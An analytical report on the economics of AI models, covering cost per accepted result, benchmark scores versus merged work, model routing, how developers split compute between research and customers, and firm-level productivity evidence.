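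The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which is wrong for tasks a model cannot do at all. In a test of office work described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks, and retrying such tasks mostly adds cost.

If a person takes over after one failed attempt, the buyer pays for one check with either model, so checking no longer affects the choice. The stronger model is worth its price if:

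Increase in acceptance rate × cost of a person doing the task > extra cost of an attempt

In the same example, the threshold is again $2.12, but it now applies to what a person would cost instead of what a solved task is worth.

### A freelance project and an office task

The dearer model can win even when it fails most of the time. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached the client's standard in 15.8% of projects and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.3%. The testers limited spending to $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. Treating those limits as the cost of an attempt gives these costs per accepted project:

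| | No checking | 15-minute check | One-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $949 | $1,098 | $1,544 |
| Opus 4.8 | $602 | $886 | $1,735 |

Fable 5 becomes cheaper once a check takes more than about 39 minutes. A check that long is plausible for this work, since the checker has to open 3D models and video files in professional software. The true costs are lower than these figures, because most projects finished before reaching the limit. But a buyer who could hire a freelancer for $800 should probably use neither model.

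Replacing the human checker with an AI one would make the costs look lower than they are. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%. A buyer relying on that judge would think an accepted project cost $266 in tokens, not $602. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a buyer could use it to choose between models but not to decide whether a model is worth buying.

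On routine work, the more expensive model can easily be worse value. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) tested the two models on 47 jobs in office applications such as Gmail and Salesforce. Fable 5, the more expensive model, completed all 47, and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, completed 45.

Suppose a stronger and a weaker model have those success rates, and an attempt costs 85 cents with the stronger model and 21 cents with the weaker one. That is roughly what the opening example's tokens would cost at the current list prices of Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, respectively. If checking a result takes one minute, an accepted result costs $2.42 from the stronger model and $1.86 from the weaker one. The weaker model remains cheaper until a check takes about nine minutes. But the test was small and comes from a company that sells software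 for connecting agents to such applications.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

These calculations need acceptance rates for the buyer's own work, but vendors advertise benchmark scores. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tested whether a higher score leads to more finished work.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced the company to suspend it for every customer, and access returned on July 1. Most users went back to Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real programs, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 69.2%.

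In most comparisons between models, engineers may save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, which would make it look worse than it is. The suspension avoided this problem because the government decided when people lost access to the model, while the people and their projects stayed the same.

Claude Code can record which model helped with a pull request. From public GitHub records, Hua identified 297 engineers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Hua then compared the change in each group's share of pull requests merged within seven days, much as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben.

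Fable 5's share of its users' pull requests fell from 82% to under 1% during the suspension and recovered only to 27%. Hua also followed 1,208 engineers through five ordinary upgrades between April and September, comparing the week before each with the week after. The table gives the estimates with their 95% intervals:

| | Access to Fable 5 | Ordinary upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
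| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Merged pull requests per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

The one-hour and weekly figures for upgrades include a sixth upgrade. Every interval includes zero, so an 11-point benchmark lead produced no clear gain in merged work. Engineers with access to Fable 5 did not use it for everything. For each pull request where they did use it, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

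### What a merge rate can miss

Hua checked who had merged 2,019 of the pull requests and found that the authors had merged 95% themselves. In 90% of cases, no other account had approved the change. A merge in these data therefore mostly means that the author was satisfied, and is little evidence of whether a careful reviewer would have been.

The merge rate also had little room to rise. During the suspension, Fable 5's former users still merged about 92% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about eight points. If the true effect was 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, Fable 5 led to the merging of about half of the pull requests that would otherwise have missed the one-week mark. The upgrade results are more precise, but engineers chose when to switch, and a fault in Claude Code affected the week after one of the releases.

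Hua anticipated this objection and checked results with more room to improve. Only about three quarters of pull requests merged within an hour, and that share did not clearly change either. The number merged per week has no upper limit, but its interval is wide enough to include both a small loss and a 5% gain. If output is worth what an engineer earns, a 5% gain on a monthly salary of $15,000 is worth $750 a month, almost as much as the entire $856 token bill at He and colleagues' company.

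The result is also weak evidence about harder work. Hua suspects that engineers mostly give agents tasks that older models can already do. Pull request descriptions did not get longer or mention more files after upgrades, which supports this. Two or three weeks may be too short for people to discover what else a new model can do. The data cannot show time saved on each task, since a merge counts the same whether it took ten minutes or three hours.

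A benchmark score is not a good reason for an employer to move every engineer to a more expensive model. Hua's evidence is a much weaker argument against paying for that model on the few tasks where the current one keeps failing.

### Time saved and quality lost

Experiments that measure time and quality directly have found gains from better models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report, took about 25 minutes without AI. Each task paid $15, or $30 if expert graders scored the work at least 5 out of 7.

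Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. At $94 an hour, that saves about $3 on a 25-minute task, so a model that is a year newer saves money if it adds less than that to the task's token cost.

Merali also found that a tenfold increase in training compute cut task time by about 6%, but an effect of that size could easily arise by chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that bigger models save time, though it is fair evidence that newer ones do. It is also a poor guide to today's agents, because participants used text chatbots with few tools. On tasks that required several steps in other software, the yearly gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

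When models did the analysis and writing tasks alone, the quality grades for their work rose with training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse, even though submitting those unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. A company that buys a stronger model to get better work may lose that benefit when its staff edit the output.

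This pattern may not hold in every job. An earlier paper, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), tested 13 models with 300 professional translators. Translators worked 12.3% faster and earned slightly higher grades when the model had ten times as much training compute. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, so a company with only a few licenses for a stronger model might do best to give them to junior staff first.

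### Tasks that cross the line

Extra capability is worth most on tasks that a weaker model cannot do well enough to be useful, but average gains hide these cases. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A task done at that level is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix every mistake.

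Epoch removed one task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A small improvement in the charts sharply increased the return because drafts that had needed repair became finished work.

Most of Epoch's tasks have not reached that point. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither met the employee standard. Paying for the strongest model can also be a mistake when it rarely succeeds. In the office test that The Decoder describes, Fable 5 cost over $31 per task and fully solved only 3% of the tasks, which comes to more than $1,000 for each one fully solved.

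### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

A buyer who waits pays less for the same level of capability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, so waiting a few months saves the most then.

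The total cost of a piece of work falls much more slowly. Tokens accounted for $45 of the $120 cost of an extra pull request. A 13-fold fall would cut that $45 to about $3.50, but the total would still be about $78 because people's time would cost as much as before.

Token prices and task costs can move in opposite directions. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of reading cached text by 75%.

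Bills have risen mainly because companies use more tokens. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Bain's finding that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%. With 5.5 times the tokens at half the price, a $100 bill would become $275. Bain's analysts point to companies moving to newer models and giving agents longer, more complex tasks.

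Economists call this the rebound effect. A lower price encourages extra use, which cancels some of the expected saving. In the example, the lower price should have saved $50, but extra use added $225, a rebound of 450%. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total spending rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Better models would have attracted more use even at the old price, so lower prices did not cause all of the growth in AI use.

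A larger bill is a good sign if the added results are worth more than they cost. Suppose a company buys 1,000 accepted results at $10 each. When the cost falls to $5, it buys 5,500, and its bill rises from $10,000 to $27,500. If nothing else has changed, the 4,500 added results are worth less than $10 each, because the company didn't buy them at that price. If they are worth $7.50 on average, the company gains $11,250 from them after paying for them, and it saves another $5,000 on the original 1,000.

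The gain can be much larger when a better model makes new work possible, because each new result may be worth far more than $10. A rising bill is a bad sign if the company gets the same number of accepted results, for example because agents read more text before giving the same answer. The company can check for this by dividing each month's bill by the number of accepted results.

### Sending easy tasks to cheaper models

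A company doesn't have to choose one model for all its work. Routing means sending each task to the cheapest model that is likely to do it well. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into one score, which is a reasonable starting point because, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explains, one of the tests asks whether the people who maintain a program would merge the model's code. The prices are for a million tokens:

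| | Score | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $2 | $10 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in October, at about 15% of the cost per task. List prices can understate the difference in cost between models. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but roughly four times as much per test task ($26.54 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and $5.98 in its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). The ratio is only approximate because Opus was tested on an older version of the index.

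Two assessments from November suggest that much everyday work does not need the top model. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the strongest models will bring a commercial return mainly in a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance.

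Suppose a company has 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones. The weaker model costs 21 cents an attempt and completes 96% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. The stronger model costs 85 cents and completes 100% and 70%. A person finishes each failed task at a cost of $10:

| | Tokens | Finishing failed tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model for everything | $210 | $1,920 | $2,130 |
| Stronger model for everything | $850 | $600 | $1,450 |
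| Easy tasks to the weaker model, hard ones to the stronger | $338 | $920 | $1,258 |

Routing cuts the token bill by 60% compared with using the stronger model for everything, but it cuts the total cost by only 13%. A manager who judges routing by the token bill would overestimate the saving and could conclude that the weaker model should do everything, which has the highest total cost.

Sending an easy task to the stronger model wastes 24 cents, but sending a hard task to the weaker one wastes $4.36, so the company should use the stronger model whenever a task has more than about a 5% chance of being hard. The sorting has to be automatic, because ten seconds of an engineer's time costs more than the 24 cents saved by sending an easy task to the weaker model.

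A buyer can also try every task on the weaker model first and pass only the rejected work to the stronger one. This suits work that automated tests can check at almost no cost. When a person has to check each attempt, every rejection means paying for a second check. For the easy tasks above, starting with the stronger model becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $15, or roughly ten minutes of an engineer's time.

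## How AI developers divide compute between research and customers

An AI developer's token prices have to cover more than the chips that answer requests. They also help pay for research, which needs the same chips. An hour of chip time can go to any of four uses:

1. Training a model for release.
2. Experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before the developer risks it on a large one.
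3. Internal agents, which write code and run experiments for the developer's own staff.
4. Serving customers, whether they pay or not.

Experiments use more compute than the final training run of a released model. Epoch AI found that final runs took a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies at the frontier have many plausible ideas and must test them to find the few that work.

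Internal agents are the hardest use of compute to measure. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to company figures that Willison quotes. Agents did much of that work, but none of the estimates below lists their compute separately.

### Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic

| | Period | Research and training | Serving customers |
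|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Up to 73% | 27% |

The 2024 shares come from press reports, collected by Epoch AI, that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. The 2025 estimate is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the half-year at $8.9 billion and estimates that less than a third of it served customers. The 27% in the table uses Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers. The $9.7 billion given earlier for research compute exceeds the whole compute bill, so it must include other costs, such as salaries. It matches the $9.74 billion that R&D World gives for Anthropic's entire research and development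 (R&D) budget.

The table is poor evidence that Anthropic favors research more than OpenAI does, because it compares different years and OpenAI's split changed a lot in a single year. The companies also count compute differently. Anthropic pays for the compute when a customer uses Claude through a partner's cloud. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute when customers used its models that way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so including it, as Anthropic does, would raise the share that served OpenAI's customers.

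### What an experiment costs when customers are waiting

Developers record an experiment in their accounts at the price of the chip time it uses. If customers are waiting for the same chips, the real cost is the revenue those chips would have earned, which economists call the opportunity cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar of compute that served customers. An experiment that used $1 million of compute could therefore have cost the company almost $7 million in sales. The loss was probably smaller, because a customer who reaches a usage limit may come back later.

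Customers had to wait for compute for much of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported on usage limits in April and concluded that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that rapid growth had sharply increased the company's need for computing power, and Parekh said the shortage was restricting that growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

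Microsoft could have reported higher growth for its cloud service, Azure, by giving outside customers more of its chips. According to Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, it prioritized its own software because that software earns higher margins and keeps customers for longer.

Withheld models are weaker evidence of a chip shortage. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to approved organizations, but Sacra's *Anthropic* notes that Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.1 widely, so a lack of chips does not explain the restriction.

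A developer can also pay more to rent extra chips at short notice. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of this short-term compute in the third quarter, roughly half of its compute bill. When such chips are available, the developer pays the higher rent to run an experiment but doesn't lose sales.

### How research brings in revenue

Better models win customers. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users disliking several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. This is one commentator's interpretation, and summer may also have reduced use. Hua's study found no clear gain in merged work from newer models, so customers may switch for benefits that merge counts don't measure, or may not benefit from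 switching at all.

Research also lets developers get more from each chip. Anthropic told investors about "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train the same model with less compute. With a fourfold multiplier, training takes a quarter of the compute it did before. Anthropic also used internal agents to get Claude running on new types of chips. This used to take dozens of engineers several months, but Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days, which let Anthropic buy from another supplier during a shortage.

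Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work. Better software and hardware could both have contributed.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents in late 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72. The ratio includes compute used for research, so a developer could raise it for a quarter or two by canceling experiments. A rising ratio is therefore weak evidence that inference became cheaper.

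### Payback on one model generation

A model generation pays for itself if:

Monthly revenue that depends on the model × gross margin × months before replacement > cost of research and training

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough calculation for a top model:

- Cost: $4 billion. Anthropic spent about $1.6 billion a month on R&D in the first half of 2026. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 12 weeks, and Fable 5.2 came 10 weeks later, so each generation has to carry about two and a half months of R&D.
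- Revenue: $2 billion a month. This assumes that Anthropic would have lost about half of its second-quarter revenue without the new model.
- Gross margin: 60%. PitchBook estimated 44% before Anthropic published its accounts. The $2.4 billion figure for customer compute implies 85%, but that leaves out other costs, such as the cloud companies' share of sales.
- Months before replacement: four. *The Epoch Brief* put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed ones.

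The model then earns $1.2 billion a month after serving costs. It pays back its $4 billion in a little over three months and makes $0.8 billion by the end of the fourth. The next table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 billion to $3 billion | −$0.2 billion to +$1.8 billion |
| Gross margin | 44% to 85% | −$0.5 billion to +$2.8 billion |
| Monthly revenue | $1 billion to $3.9 billion | −$1.6 billion to +$5.4 billion |
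| Months before replacement | 2.5 to 12 | −$1.0 billion to +$10.4 billion |

The answer depends most on the time before replacement, mainly because that time is so uncertain. Doubling the revenue or the margin would help as much as doubling the time, but a 60% margin can't double. The upper limit of 12 months is a guess for customers who rarely switch.

What replaces the model also matters. When Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5, Anthropic could keep the customers and reuse much of the research, whereas a cheaper rival takes revenue away or forces a price cut. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Rivals can also pay for a stronger model's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic told investors that distillation had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue before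 it clamped down on the practice.

A developer can report losses even if every generation of its models pays for itself. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, or by about a third every two and a half months. If research costs grow as fast, the $4.8 billion from this generation goes toward a successor that costs $5.3 billion. The developer then reports a loss of $0.5 billion, although this generation made money. A developer whose models never earned back their costs could report the same loss, so the revenue from each model is needed to tell the two cases apart.

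### Why developers put research before profit

OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to capefearadvisors, against revenue of about $13 billion. A developer that stopped research could report much better financial results for a few months, until customers moved to newer models.

Anthropic's leaders have a larger reason to spend compute on research. Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI improves the next AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in spring 2026, estimated that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. This is one observer's estimate, and faster engineering speeds up research only while there are enough chips for experiments.

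Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to balancing its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Its directors may therefore accept a lower profit, but this status doesn't show that any particular experiment serves that purpose.

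Developers disagree about how far ahead to spend on compute. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of taking reckless risks with their spending. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand and would be hurt by its caution. Anthropic's use of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter supports Kim's argument. But Anthropic has since made very large compute commitments of its own, and Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup them.

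### Kaplan's 10^26 operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms, more than additional compute, had driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

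A training run of that size is small relative to Anthropic's budget. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, or 3.5% of the $4 billion in the payback calculation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025. Together, they could finish the run in under two and a half days.

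Kaplan's statement is strong evidence that not every advance in capability needs a much larger training run. It is much weaker evidence that capability can advance without growing research budgets, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing efficient, because it has presented its compute multipliers to investors as an advantage over rivals.

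Epoch AI, working from outside the developers, tries to separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms by comparing models' capability with the compute used to train them. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, these comparisons understate progress in algorithms.

The total compute bill overstates the price of capability because it includes the compute used to serve customers. Part of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter went to serving customers, and that part would grow with demand even if research stopped. But $140 million is far too low a price for a new frontier model, since it leaves out the failed experiments. A follower can avoid many of those failures by copying what worked, so algorithmic progress can make capability cheaper for everyone while giving the company that paid for it less time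 to earn a return.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). No customer had ordered the proof, so the project is a good test of whether developers spend compute for show.

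The mathematics campaign's 880,000 agent-hours allow a rough cost estimate. In a biology search that Sacra describes, 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 10,500 tokens per agent-hour. At that rate, the mathematics campaign would have used about 9 billion tokens, which would cost about $370,000 at $40 per million, the current list price for output from OpenAI's strongest public model. If each agent instead wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, the cost would be about $6.3 million. Text that the agents read would add to either figure, and an unreleased model might cost more to run.

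Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour. Even by the higher estimate, one mathematics campaign would use little more than an hour of that budget, and twenty would use less than a day. The campaigns therefore explain almost none of the growth in compute spending, unless the developers also made hundreds of expensive failed attempts.

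In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that using famous problems as benchmarks damages mathematics, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. This is close to Goodhart's law. A solved problem was a good sign of new understanding when people had to develop the ideas themselves, but a developer that wants the solution for its own sake has less reason to make the proof instructive.

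Some of these proofs contain ideas with wider use. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, wrote that the method extends easily to a more general version of the problem. Developers may also learn to coordinate thousands of agents on one long task, a skill customers would pay for. Because a computer can check a formal proof, a developer can use successful proofs to train later models without paying people to grade them.

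There is little evidence so far that scientific research earns AI developers money. Sacra finds no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from it at Anthropic. Despite their skill at proofs, the newest models were also not good enough for the office work in Hong's November test. The benefit to reputation is easier to see. Anthropic promoted Fable 5.2 by announcing that it had solved two open problems in black hole physics. But research can also bring bad publicity. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

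The campaigns are not compute spent for its own sake, because they aimed at a result outsiders could check. Each cost a few million dollars, so a small improvement in a product that earns billions would repay the developer. But any harm to mathematics falls on other people and is not counted in the developer's return.

### What developers would have to publish

To judge the split, outsiders would need each developer's quarterly chip-hours for the four uses, with free and paying customers counted separately. Spending figures alone would mislead, because an hour of short-term compute costs more than an hour under a long contract. OpenAI has disclosed that its total capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later, but not how the chips were used. Spending data is also incomplete, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses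 in 2025.

Developers would also have to count compute on partners' clouds in the same way, and report how many paid requests they turned away or delayed. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether an experiment used chips that customers needed or chips that would have sat idle.

Calculating payback requires each model's monthly gross profit and the cost of the research behind it. Developers have good reason to keep current figures from their rivals. Publishing them a year late would help rivals much less, because the model and its price would be several generations old by then.

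## Looking for gains in company accounts and national statistics

An AI developer can earn back its research costs even if its customers gain nothing, as long as they keep paying. If customers do gain, their accounts should eventually show higher sales from the same staff or lower costs for the same sales. If enough of them gain, national statistics should show it too.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Company accounts rarely record hours, so researchers often use sales per employee instead. Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined. When a bakery buys a second oven and bakes more bread with the same staff, its labor productivity rises, but its total factor productivity rises only if the extra bread is worth more than the oven costs. Total factor productivity is therefore closer to a measure of commercial return.

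### Better-run firms adopt first

Suppose sales per employee grew by 3% last year at firms that had adopted AI and by 1% at firms that had not. The two-point gap may not be an effect of AI, because well-run firms tend to try new tools early. If these adopters would have grown by 3% anyway, AI contributed nothing.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the British data, larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI, as were firms whose productivity had grown faster in 2025. Faster growth could be a result of using AI or a sign of the good management that led the firm to adopt it, so comparing productivity growth instead of productivity levels doesn't isolate AI's effect.

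Researchers can address this in two main ways. They can check whether adopters were already improving faster than other firms before they adopted, or they can look for differences in adoption that are unrelated to how well a firm is run.

### Companies that hired AI specialists

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, took the first approach with US public companies. They measured a company's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. Companies that raised this share faster also had faster productivity growth between 2018 and 2024.

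Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of a company's AI workforce share was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker over six years, and 7.5 points more in total factor productivity. In a bell-shaped distribution, a company one standard deviation above the average is ahead of about 84% of the others. If sales per worker grew by 12% over six years at a company with average growth in AI workforce share, they would be expected to grow by about 18% at an otherwise similar company one standard deviation above it, or roughly one extra point a year.

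Sales per worker can rise without any real improvement. A company that closes a factory and buys the parts abroad has fewer employees and the same sales. According to Long, offshoring does not explain the results, and neither do acquisitions, industry shocks, the pandemic or earlier productivity trends. The check on earlier trends matters most because it accounts for companies that were already improving faster, though not for a company whose new managers hired AI specialists and made other improvements at the same time.

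Babina and colleagues trace the gains to organization capital, the lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm, which employees build up through their work. Suppose an insurer's AI staff turn 20 years of claims decisions into a system that helps every new employee assess a claim. The insurer can keep using that system, and a rival can't buy it. The researchers estimate from job descriptions that 58% of AI jobs build this kind of knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build it.

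Babina writes in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains build gradually over several years and are especially strong at firms that began with less organization capital. This delay may explain why the researchers found no link between AI investment and productivity in the decade before. Better AI after 2018 could also explain the change.

Hiring AI specialists is different from buying tokens, because a company can multiply its token bill without hiring anyone, and employees may use the tokens for answers they read once and forget. Babina warns in a review with the same title that some datasets capture AI capability built inside a firm while others capture outsourcing, and the two can lead to different conclusions. The study period also ended in 2024, before companies began running up large bills for agents. Agents can now help build systems like the insurer's,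 so tokens may create organization capital too, but this study is not evidence that they do. A buyer can check by asking what the company would still have if it canceled its AI subscriptions.

### American adoption rates as a test of European firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Investment Bank, took the second approach. It used data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States, and assigned each European firm the AI adoption rate of comparable American firms instead of relying on the firm's own decision to adopt. Good management at a German firm cannot change how many American firms use AI, so this removes the main source of bias.

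With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Among American firms that resemble a group of German machinery makers, 40% use AI. Among those that resemble a group of Italian furniture makers, 15% do.
2. Actual adoption is 25 percentage points higher among the German firms than among the Italian ones.
3. After adjusting for other differences, labor productivity is 1% higher in the German group.
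4. If adoption explains the whole difference, each adopter gained 1% ÷ 0.25, or 4%.

The researchers' actual estimate was also 4%. The method fails if something else affects both sides of the Atlantic. For example, a worldwide surge in machinery orders could lead American firms to invest in AI and also raise productivity in Germany. The German gain would then be counted as an effect of AI.

Medium and large firms gained the most. Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms also need to invest in software, data or training to get the full benefit. A large firm can spread the cost over more employees. Suppose each employee produces €80,000 a year and organizing a firm's data costs €300,000. A 4% gain is worth €3.2 million a year to a firm with 1,000 employees, which recovers the cost in about five weeks. A firm with 20 employees would gain €64,000 a year and need almost five years, even if it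 could achieve the same 4%.

A 4% rise in labor productivity is not a 4% return, because the firm may have paid for more capital to get it. The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening, or more capital per worker. In a standard calculation where capital accounts for 30% of output, a firm needs about 14% more capital per worker to raise labor productivity by 4% through capital alone. At an unchanged cost of capital, the extra capital costs about 4% of output, which uses up the gain. The researchers' reasoning relies on the finding that adopters did not cut jobs, but that would also be true of a firm that became more efficient and sold more. If efficiency explains part of the 4%, the return is better than this calculation suggests.

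### What executives say they gained

Researchers can avoid comparing firms by asking executives what AI changed. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior finance executives in the United States around the end of 2025 (an earlier version of the study reported nearly 750).

The researchers measured the gain in two ways. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, which gives the perceived gain. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted one from the other. If AI raised revenue by 1% and reduced staff by 0.2%, the implied gain is 1.2%. The perceived figures below come from the earlier version by Baslandze and colleagues, the implied ones from the later version:

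| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain in output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Perceived gains were three times the implied gains in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay. Employees may finish some tasks faster while spending other hours on experiments and training that bring in no revenue yet, and customers may take time to pay more for better service. This is the start of a J-curve, in which productivity first falls after a firm adopts a new technology and later rises above its old level. The researchers note that the perceived gain for 2025 matches the implied gain for 2026, which is consistent with revenue following a year later.

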